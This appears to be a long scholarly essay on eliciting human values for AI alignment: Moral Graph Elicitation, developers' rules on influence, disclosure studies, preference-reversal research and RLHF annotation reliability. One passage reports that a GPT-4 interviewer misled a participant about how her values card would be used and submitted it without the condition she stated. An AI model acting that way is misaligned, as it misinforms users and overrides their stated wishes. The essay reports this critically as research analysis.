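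Some preferences may also be missing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure one without political freedoms. They may prefer neither option without regarding the two as equally good. The daughter can test whether this is true of her. Suppose she can't choose between home care and a nursing home, and then the home-care agency cuts its price by £10 a week. If she had valued the two options equally, the discount should settle the choice. If she is still torn, she did not value them equally, and the Bradley-Terry formula can't describe her preferences, because it gives every option a numerical score. A system that records her preference as 50% would wrongly treat the options as tied. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two experiments in which about half the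 participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

Preferences also change, and as Bob's case showed, it is hard to say which version of a person a system should serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the solution is to align an assistant with a standard for its role, that of a good assistant, rather than with the user's preferences as such. A good assistant admits that it may be wrong about what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets the user's values change through reflection but does not manipulate them, and it takes other people into account, which in the daughter's case would include her father.

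They add that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. When annotators compare two outputs in RLHF, they usually judge which better meets a standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than report what they want for themselves.

A standard can be written down and argued about, which supports disclosure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standard. But a standard like "respects her autonomy" leaves much open about what to ask a frightened woman first, so two assistants could both claim to follow it while asking about quite different things.

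### From a slogan to a values card

For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built an interviewer that guides people towards a particular way of describing their values and then shows them the result. They call the whole process Moral Graph Elicitation. The interviewer ran on GPT-4, a leading model at the time that is now several generations old.

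Their theory of values comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought of values as criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend might look for one that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because it concerns something she cherishes.

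To make this concrete enough for a machine, Klingefjord and colleagues ask what a person pays attention to when she chooses. They call each thing she attends to an attentional policy. A policy is constitutive if she regards paying attention to that thing as part of living well, and not just as a means to something else. They define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in a certain kind of choice. The values card lists these policies under a title and a one-line summary. On this definition, "honesty" covers several values, because one person who wants to be honest attends to the strength of her evidence while another attends to whether her words feel true to herself.

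Participants picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. One involved a Christian girl considering an abortion, another involved a parent whose ten-year-old would not do his homework, and the third was about what weapons the January 6th rioters had used. The interviewer then asked what ChatGPT should consider in replying.

Many people answer that kind of question with a slogan or a rule. The interviewer then usually asked what the person pays attention to when she makes a choice based on the value she is describing. If she offered a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protects. If she had no answer, it could ask for a story from her own life, or ask about somebody she admires and what that person would notice. It kept asking questions until it could write a card, which she could then ask it to change.

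One published interview shows how this worked. A woman began by writing that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. Asked about her own experience, she said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself. She said she had since matured in her faith. She remembered being scared, and said she now thinks of how others would feel. Her later answers were far from her first, and a survey that offered only "pro-life" and "pro-choice" would not have recorded the difference.

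The card is less impressive. It is titled "Religious Adherence" and leaves out her fear and her concern for how others feel. One item concerns feelings of "loyalty and blessing", though she had mentioned neither. The interviewer had also asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, which a rater looking for neutral questions would call leading. She replied that it did, in almost the same words.

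When the interviewer showed her the card, she approved of it for Christians but objected to ChatGPT encouraging people of other religions to follow theirs. The interviewer replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. She said "No." The interviewer then asked whether the card was accurate for her own conversations with ChatGPT only, and she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians." The interviewer submitted the card without that condition.

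This matters for a view that rests on openness. She saw the card and objected to it, but the interviewer's explanation was misleading about the point she had raised, because Klingefjord and colleagues were collecting cards to help shape a model that everyone would use.

### From cards to a graph

A collection of cards doesn't determine what a model should do when two of them conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore asked participants which values were wiser than others. They define one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first might clarify what was important about the second, or balance it against something else that matters.

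Before that step, the system merged cards that seemed to express the same value. After each interview, it searched a shared pool for a matching card and, if it found one, showed the participant that card instead of her own. "Loyalty and blessing" may have come from such a replacement, though the transcript doesn't show whether it did.

GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. In the parenting case, someone who had wanted to instil discipline might realise that she actually wanted a sense of achievement, and that curiosity was a better route to it. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the system added an arrow from the first card to the second, labelled with the context. Participants did not rank every pair. For example, they did not think someone became wiser by moving from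 igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment, because those concern different goods.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, to find the leading value for each context. Suppose one person judges card A wiser than card B, and another judges card D wiser than card A. If we only count votes, A and D tie with one each. PageRank puts D ahead because D also gets some of the support that A received from B.

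They ran the process with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the process produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. In surveys afterwards, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well. When participants saw their own card beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, 89% agreed their card's position was fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% had gained respect for the other participants. People whose first message sounded ideological were just as likely as the rest to say their values had come across.

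Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that people with relevant experience would have more influence without anyone appointing them as experts. In 60 of the abortion conversations, the participant had had an abortion or considered one, and these participants most often produced the card "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, that card rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly by a plain count of votes. This result is encouraging, but it concerns one card on one topic, and only 22% of those 60 conversations, or about 13, produced the card.

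The stories worry me less as a design than the results do as evidence of agreement. 

GPT-4 had instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants were partly judging its storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk of model bias. The obvious check is to write an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction, from curiosity to discipline, and show it to a different group. If a majority also called that a gain in wisdom, the arrow would mostly reflect how well GPT-4 tells stories rather than which value is wiser.

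In an appendix, they also take the 89% to mean that people endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. But someone can think her card's position is fair because the vote was fair, and still prefer her card.

### What the 97% figure shows

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants reached a values card, including people who had started with a slogan. They take this as evidence that people can describe their values in this form if someone asks the right questions.

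However, the interviewer's job was to produce a card. It kept asking until it had enough material, it could switch approach when one failed, and a language model can write a plausible card from very little. Participants also had a reason to finish, because they came through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. So even if nearly everyone ended up with a card, that doesn't show what they valued before the interview.

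Participants' approval of their cards is better evidence, but people approve of many flattering descriptions of themselves. A card about "humility" or "authenticity" would suit nearly anyone. In a follow-up, 95% said a merged card represented them well, and some of those cards came from other people's interviews. That result could mean either that the merging was accurate or that the cards were easy to agree with.

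Testing whether people can pick out their own card would help to separate these explanations. After the interview, a researcher could show each participant her card among four others written for the same question, with the wording evened out so that she couldn't recognise her own phrases. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If people did little better than that, or rated the other four cards as highly as their own, the 97% would mostly reflect the interviewer.

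Success on that test wouldn't be enough, because she might recognise a value she formed during the interview. So the researcher should also ask her, before the interview, to describe a few difficult decisions she has made. Judges who haven't seen the interview could then try to match the cards to the decisions. If they succeeded well above chance, the cards would capture something that had guided her before the interview.

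Later work has developed the theory more than it has tested the interview. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present Moral Graph Elicitation as a step towards aligning assistants with standards instead of preferences. Li describes a 2025 paper by Edelman and others that distinguishes thin values, which come with little justification, from thick ones, which come with enough for people to judge whether they should guide a system. Thin values are risky because they may result from manipulation or addiction. This argument concerns what a record of someone's values should contain, so it doesn't affect the 97% figure.

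Li's own concern is that people with more time and resources may dominate processes that ask participants to articulate their values, because the work falls on the participants. A carer with no free evenings, for example, is unlikely to spend time correcting a values card.

### The developers' written rules

Companies that build AI assistants have published rules on influence, and OpenAI has changed its rules. The 2024 edition, summarised in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, included instructions to ask clarifying questions when necessary and the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In 2025 OpenAI instead described a balance between not steering users with an agenda and understanding their goals, clarifying assumptions and giving critical feedback where appropriate. Critical feedback seems useless if it never changes anyone's mind, so the newer rules forbid steering with an agenda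 but allow influence through feedback.

The 2025 Model Spec also counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible forms of steering. An assistant that asked ten questions about falls and none about the garden could break the rule against steering even if none of the questions were loaded, but only if it had an agenda, and the charity's assistant did not have one.

Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) comes closer to the disclosure view. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions by their own reasoning. They add that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This test resembles the publicity rule that Thaler and Sunstein borrowed from Rawls, and it has the same gap. A model that sincerely thinks falls are the sensible place to start would be comfortable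 saying so, and it could pass the test without telling the daughter that there were other places to start.

### Whether disclosure undoes influence

The main objection to the disclosure view is that people may be steered just as much when they know about the guidance. Fisher and colleagues concede that this applies to their own transparency proposals. They cite experiments in which politically biased models still influenced people who were aware of the bias.

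A study of medical decisions comes closer to the daughter's case. George Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Warning: You are about to be nudged* (2015), had people complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments someone would want if too ill to say. The form came with some options already selected. The researchers told people about these defaults either before they chose or afterwards, with a chance to revise, and the defaults still affected their choices. This result suggests that nudges don't depend on deceit, which helps those who defend them, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that disclosure will protect people from influence.

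Disclosure can even make things worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A company that has warned its users about its interest in nursing homes might likewise feel freer to promote them.

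Defenders of disclosure can reply that, besides helping to cancel the influence, it lets people object, as the woman in the abortion interview did, or use a different assistant. It also helps people outside the conversation. The daughter can't tell from one exchange that an assistant always starts with falls, but a journalist with a thousand transcripts and a published account of how the assistant chooses its questions could check whether the two match. This is a good reply as far as regulation goes, but it offers less to the daughter, who has to decide this month.

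For her, how the assistant discloses its guidance probably matters more than whether it does. "This assistant may be biased" gives her nothing to act on. "I'm asking about falls because you mentioned them first, but we could start with what he enjoys" explains the choice of question and offers her another. None of these studies tested a disclosure like that in an interview about values, though it would not be hard to do. Researchers could open half the conversations with falls and half with what the father enjoys, and give a random half of each group the explanation and the offer to switch. Suppose that without this disclosure, 60% of people who started with falls chose a nursing home, compared with 45% of the others. If the disclosure cut that gap from 15 points to 3, it would have removed most of the influence that technique was supposed to remove. If the gap stayed at 15, the company could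 truthfully say that it had told everyone, but people who were asked about falls first would still be choosing nursing homes more often.

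## Whether people have values that exist before the question

Families may still choose nursing homes more often when an assistant opens by mentioning falls, even after it has explained itself. They may not have wanted anything in particular before it asked, in which case neither opening brought them closer to saying what they really wanted.

Some psychologists think people construct many preferences on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. Many economists think people already have preferences but need practice to find them. Both sides rely mostly on experiments in which researchers ask for the same information in two ways and compare the answers.

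### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payout. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

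Anyone with a settled value for each bet should ask a higher price for the one she chose. Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 did the opposite at every opportunity. Whenever they had chosen the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic then repeated the experiment with buying prices, and again with 14 students who saw every bet three times and played for real money. Their figures give these rates of reversal:

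| Experiment | Chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

Careless people would produce some reversals too. To test this explanation, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a person truly prefers the safer bet with probability p in both tasks, and sometimes reports the opposite by mistake. Let a be the share of cases in which people chose the safer bet and also priced it higher, and d the share in which they did both for the long shot. Let b and c be the shares of the two kinds of reversal. Then, whatever the error rates,

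p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment the right-hand side is 0.295, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. The other two experiments also gave impossible values. If p were one half, the two kinds of reversal would also be equally common, and they clearly were not.

Lichtenstein and Slovic preferred the explanation that people use different methods for the two tasks. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets can compare them feature by feature. The second experiment supported this explanation. When the long shot carried a bigger loss, more people chose the safer bet, but their prices hardly changed. When the long shot offered a bigger win, people priced it higher but chose it no more often.

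The results rule out the possibility that people have a single settled preference and make only random errors in reporting it. They don't rule out a settled preference plus a bias that affects only prices, in which case the choices would be the better guide. But the results can't show that the choices were the unbiased answers without a normative assumption.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had played for money and pressed them to resolve their reversals. In one transcript, a student had chosen the safer bet three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer with no bet. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how this trick worked. The other two refused,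 insisting that their original answers expressed their true feelings. The nine who changed their answers may have been correcting a mistake, but the interviewers became increasingly directive until people agreed, so it is hard to tell whether the new answers reflected the students' views or the interviewers'.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found preference reversals among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lost money on average.

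An assistant could produce a similar reversal in the daughter's answers. If it asks which arrangement she would rather have for her father, she may choose care at home. But if it asks how much each is worth to her per month, she may name a higher figure for the nursing home, because meals and nurses are easier to price than a garden. If the system recorded only one of these answers, its record would not show that the other question could reverse her preference.

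### Wordings and numbers that move answers

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. A second group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% took the certain option, although its outcome was the same as in the first group.

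A person with a settled view about gambling with lives should answer both versions alike if they take them to describe the same programmes. David Mandel, in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), found that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". For them the two versions described different programmes, so they could have had a firm preference and still have switched answers.

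The pollster Donald Rugg found an even simpler wording effect in 1941. Of the Americans who gave an opinion, 54% said that the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy. When the question was whether the country should allow such speeches, 75% said no. Taken literally, these results mean that about a fifth of the public wanted the government neither to allow the speeches nor to forbid them. Bregje Holleman argues in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (1999) that both questions measure the same attitude, but people with mild views tend to say no to either because "forbid" and "allow" both sound strong. If she is right, the wording changed which answer fitted people's attitudes but did not change the attitudes themselves.

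In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tried to influence people with an obviously meaningless number. They had business students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, say whether they would buy various products at that price, and then name the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly everyone valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines more than the other.

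That combination suggests that people can rank options consistently without having a stable price for any of them. The daughter might always rank one nursing home above another, while the most she says she would pay depends on whether the assistant has just mentioned £900 or £1,600 a week.

Attempts to replicate these effects have had mixed results. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the disease and forbid/allow experiments with more than 6,000 people. The disease effect was roughly half its original size, and the forbid/allow effect was larger than Rugg's. The anchoring result replicated less well. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis used the same procedure with ordinary goods and found very weak effects. They found none with lotteries. Wording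 can clearly change answers, but the evidence doesn't show that an irrelevant number can usually triple what someone will pay.

### Answers from people with no opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse suspected that many survey respondents had no opinion on the questions they answered. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

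Converse checked whether people had simply changed their minds between surveys. If opinions had drifted gradually, answers four years apart should have agreed less than answers two years apart. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, they agreed about equally well. That is what would happen if a small group held firm opinions and everybody else answered at random each time. Researchers now call these random answers non-attitudes.

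In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen offered a different reading of the same interviews. Someone whose opinion hasn't changed can answer a vague question differently each time because she interprets it differently. When Achen corrected for this kind of error, the underlying opinions looked much more stable. An interviewer who agrees with Achen should write a clearer question or ask several and combine the answers, while one who agrees with Converse should make it easy for people to say they have no view.

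There is good evidence that some people need that option. When George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, around a third gave an opinion on it. The daughter could do the same if an assistant asked whether she preferred a "person-centred" or a "relationship-centred" care plan. She would probably guess at the difference and pick one, which the assistant would then list among her priorities.

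### When being asked changes what people do

Asking a question may affect what people later do, as well as how they answer. In *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (1987), Anthony Greenwald and colleagues asked students shortly before an election whether they expected to vote. Of those students, 87% voted, compared with 62% of a group who had not been asked. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect.

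The original experiment was small, and a larger attempt to repeat it found no effect on turnout. Pooled results from many experiments suggest a modest effect. Chantelle Wood and colleagues (2016) combined 116 tests of questions about people's intentions or predictions and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Angela Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), who included only randomised trials about health behaviour, found an average of 0.09 and saw signs that journals had favoured positive results. If half of people would have done something anyway, an effect of 0.24 would raise that to about 59%, and 0.09 to about 54%.

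For a single person these are small changes, but an assistant that asks a million people whether they expect to visit a nursing home this month could lead to many extra visits. People may act differently after a question without having gained a new value. A question about voting may remind someone of a duty she already accepts, or she may vote because she told somebody she would. The experiments measured what people did, so they can't show whether a question created a value or brought an existing one to mind.

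### Preferences that people discover with practice

The economist Charles Plott gave the main alternative to construction in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Under his discovered preference hypothesis, people start with only a rough idea of what they want, and their early choices are confused and impulsive. As they choose repeatedly and experience the results, their choices come to express consistent preferences. The reversals that psychologists find would then show how people choose when a task is unfamiliar.

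Plott had tried to discredit the psychologists' finding of preference reversals before. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), he and David Grether added real payments and removed other possible causes, but the reversals persisted. He later wrote in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour, and that economists keep the theory because no alternative accomplishes as much.

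Practice reduces some anomalies. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) played the money-draining trick on people who reversed their preferences, and the reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List studied people at a sports-card fair. Ordinary collectors tended to keep whichever of two items he had given them, while experienced dealers swapped about as often as they would if they had no attachment to it. Jason van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker (2006) found that practice made choices between gambles more consistent only when people saw how each gamble turned out.

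Becoming more consistent with practice doesn't prove that people have discovered values they already had. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden had people trade lotteries repeatedly, and their bids became more consistent because they moved towards the prices seen in earlier rounds. A daughter who visits six nursing homes and hears six managers call £1,500 a week reasonable may also develop a settled view of what care is worth from the prices she was told.

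*Preference discovery* (2025) reports an online experiment in which researchers assigned each participant a hidden payoff for each of a set of fictitious goods. Participants began with guesses about the payoffs and learned the real ones by trying the goods. They learned most of the payoffs but not all, reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds, and tried fewer new goods as time went on. This shows that people can discover preferences that already exist, and that they may stop looking too soon. It can't show that people have such preferences in ordinary life, because the researchers assigned the preferences in the experiment.

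Kahneman moved between these positions. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) recounts that Kahneman and Tversky's early work on risky choices treated inconsistencies as mistakes that people would normally correct if they could. Kahneman later rejected a similar claim, Plott's hypothesis. Sugden doubts that people who choose inconsistently have consistent preferences underneath. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) describes Sugden's complaint that economists who look for people's "latent" preferences rely on a problematic idea of an inner rational agent. An AI system that corrects the daughter's answers to match what she would want on calm reflection relies on the same idea.

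The case that people have values before they are asked is stronger for broad values. Psychologists often measure these by asking how much respondents resemble someone who, for example, thinks it important to live in secure surroundings or to help the people around him. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that people largely kept their position relative to others. That would be unlikely if they made up an answer each time.

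Even so, giving people the same questionnaire twice shows only that their answers are stable under that wording. Broad values also don't determine most practical choices. Two daughters could care equally about security and kindness all their lives and still make opposite decisions about their father.

### Unstable answers in AI training data

Companies train AI systems on very large numbers of human judgments, usually collecting each one only once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers have put great effort into combining these judgments without first checking whether they express preferences. When two annotators disagree because they hold different values, a developer can train a system to respect both, but an annotator who had no view and clicked something to finish the task hasn't expressed a value for the system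 to respect.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort reliable and unreliable answers into four types. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. In each example, one annotator scored the same reply more than once.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Example | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
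| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | A fault in the task or a lapse of attention | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

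They propose four checks a developer can use, which are to repeat a question later, reword it, change the order of the options, or compare an annotator's answers to several questions about the same value. They accept that someone who chooses one option in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference. They also warn that consistent answers can mislead, because two annotators can pass every check even if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean comforting.

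PRISM contained 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that had not settled. They chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. They classified all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but none of the four exchanges about ethics or politics. These results are weak evidence that people lack values, since hardly anyone has deep feelings about a greeting.

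A second dataset, PluriHarms, is closer to the subject because annotators rated how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at requests that meant nearly the same thing but were worded differently. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across three such pairs, the same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but they differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time, so the wording evidently mattered to some people.

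Removing the more inconsistent annotators appears to have reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for about 11% of prompts, not the 18.6% that Ghafouri and colleagues report. Of their findings, this is the most likely to worry a developer. In their appendix, verdicts changed for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts when they used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to combine the two counts. They also drew the annotators in samples of five, and some verdicts would change between any two samples that small. They don't report how many changed when they removed annotators at random.

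For this test, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how widely a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, compared with her ratings in general. An annotator who thinks some questions about self-injury are dangerous and others sensible would look inconsistent, while one who rates them all at 95 would look consistent. So it isn't surprising that the "consistent" half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Filtering out the inconsistent half might remove noise, but it might also remove people who were distinguishing between prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

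Most annotators' ratings varied less within a theme than they would have by chance. This is consistent with people having some structure to their views but applying it unevenly, a more moderate conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

### Answers that move while the values stay fixed

When people answer differently after a question is changed, they may have had no value behind their answers, or the same value may have led to different answers to different questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could separate the two because they told people what to value. Everyone in their driving task learned the same scoring rule, in which each move subtracted one point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. They then randomly assigned people to groups that saw the same pairs of clips and differed only in the question they were asked.

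The comparison group saw "Which path do you prefer?" A second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and its answers moved significantly towards the clip that collected more points. A third group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was intended to shift answers towards the clip with the wiser moves. Its answers moved slightly that way, but not by enough to rule out chance.

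In a follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit, so that a bad decision could turn out well. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would judge a clip partly by where the vehicle ended up. Instead, the only significant change was towards judging the quality of the decisions. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. So a designer can change people's answers by changing a few words, but still wrongly predict the direction of the change.

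Every group had learned the same rule, and people were assigned to questions at random, so differences in values are a poor explanation for these results. People were using one set of values to answer different questions. This weakens any argument that infers from unstable answers alone that people lack values, including some readings of the disease problem. The groups had only nine or ten people each, and a question about "better immediate outcomes" does differ from one about what people "prefer". But the Bradley-Terry formula would treat both answers as the same kind of choice.

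The experiment can't show that people's own values are equally fixed. A participant could look up what a coin was worth, but the daughter has no rule that tells her what a summer in the garden is worth.

### Treating conflicting answers as evidence

In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong suggests a way for an AI system to proceed without first settling whether people's values exist before the question. He points out that people aren't thinking about most of their preferences at any given moment. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about her taste in music, but she could if a friend asked. He compares this to a translator who may be unable to recite what she knows about a language until she has a sentence to translate.

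Armstrong proposes that the system should estimate how a person would answer many short hypothetical questions, most of which it would not actually ask. He calls these one-step hypotheticals. Each would be the first such question the person had met in, say, a week. These limits are meant to give the system little chance to change her while finding out what she thinks. Some questions would concern things she had never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights.

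He expects the answers to conflict, because different phrasings will bring different considerations to mind, and he wants to keep the conflicts as information. Suppose the daughter would say yes to "Would you forgive yourself if he fell and nobody found him until morning?" and no to "Would you forgive yourself if he never saw his garden again?" By itself, the second answer would count towards care at home. If she said yes to many questions about danger and no only to questions about loss, that would suggest that his losing the garden troubles her more than the risk does. If her answers changed with every rewording, that would suggest that she had not weighed the two at all.

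A reader objected that a hypothetical question might force someone to make a choice, which she would then defend to seem consistent. Armstrong replied that the answers would partly reveal preferences and partly force choices, and that she would have nothing to defend, since the system would only be predicting her answers. This reply works for questions the system never asks. But the system has to learn how to predict her answers, and the real conversations it learns from can influence people in the usual ways. It also still needs a normative assumption about how much weight to give each conflicting answer.

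### How to tell which values were already there

Whether a value exists before the question probably depends on the kind of value. Before any assistant asked, the daughter already didn't want her father to be hurt, and driving to the hospital twice is some evidence of that. If a question led her to say otherwise, it would have distorted a value she already had. She may also have learned some preferences from experience, such as how often she can visit without resenting it.

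But she has never had to decide how much extra risk of a fall she would accept for one more year in his own house, and she can't work that out from her love for him. According to *Preference Discovery*, people are least likely to ever discover their tastes for things they rarely encounter, expect to dislike, or find very different from what they know. For many families, a nursing home meets all three conditions.

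If a person already holds a value, researchers can look for the wording that elicits it most accurately. But if several fair wordings would each lead the daughter to form a different preference, she has no single prior answer against which to measure a question's effect. The assistant can still avoid false assumptions, and it can record "she accepts the risk when we start with the garden and not when we start with the falls" instead of a single score.

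An experiment could show whether a particular preference existed before the question. Many families already use short nursing home stays to give carers a rest, so researchers could recruit several hundred who were planning one. As in the proposed test of values cards, independent judges would first predict each family's choice from its past decisions. Researchers would then randomly assign half the families to an interview that starts with questions about falls, and the rest to one that starts with what the parent enjoys. Every family would answer again after the stay and after a similar period of extra care at home, with the order of the stay and the home care also chosen at random.

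If the two halves gave different answers at first but later converged near what the judges had predicted, the families probably had a preference that the opening question had obscured. If the gap between the halves remained months later, the opening question had probably helped to form the preference. If the answers instead depended on which arrangement a family had tried first, practice would have made their preferences more consistent without revealing an existing one. A researcher who had tried the two arrangements in only one order would have mistaken that consistency for evidence of a preference the families already had.

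## Whether a useful question can be chosen impartially

Even if the daughter had a settled preference before anyone asked, an assistant would have time for perhaps ten of the thousands of questions it could ask her, and each question about falls would leave one fewer about the garden. Some formulas pick whichever question should teach the asker most, and nothing in them favours one answer over another. But someone has to give each formula a list of the things an answer might reveal.

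### How much an answer would teach

The usual formula, expected information gain, goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use it to help language models choose questions. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let θ stand for what the asker wants to know, q for a question and a for the answer. Then

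EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(a | q) × H(θ | a, q)

H(θ) is the asker's uncertainty now, and the sum is the uncertainty it expects to have left after the answer. The same quantity can also be written as

EIG(q) = H(a | q) − Σ P(θ) × H(a | θ, q)

This version takes the uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the asker knew θ. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it with the game of 20 Questions, in which one player guesses which famous person the other has in mind. "Was this person born in Antarctica?" scores about zero because the answer is "no" for every candidate. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" also scores almost nothing, because even someone who knew the person's identity would have to guess the answer. "Is this person European?" scores well because it splits the candidates evenly and has a clear answer for each.

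Suppose the care assistant thinks a daughter cares most about either safety or cost, and considers the two equally likely. It asks, "Would you pay more for a safer home?" It expects a "yes" 90% of the time from a daughter who puts safety first and 20% of the time from one who puts cost first, so 55% of the time overall. The uncertainty in that answer is 0.993 bits. If the assistant already knew which she put first, the uncertainty would average 0.595 bits. The question's expected information gain is therefore about 0.40 bits, out of a possible one bit. A "yes" would raise the probability of safety to 82%, and a "no" would raise the probability of cost to 89%.

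### How much an answer would improve a decision

The number of bits an answer provides doesn't measure how important the answer is. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, point out that a recruiter can learn one bit by asking whether a candidate would relocate and another by asking whether she prefers coffee to tea, but only the first is likely to matter.

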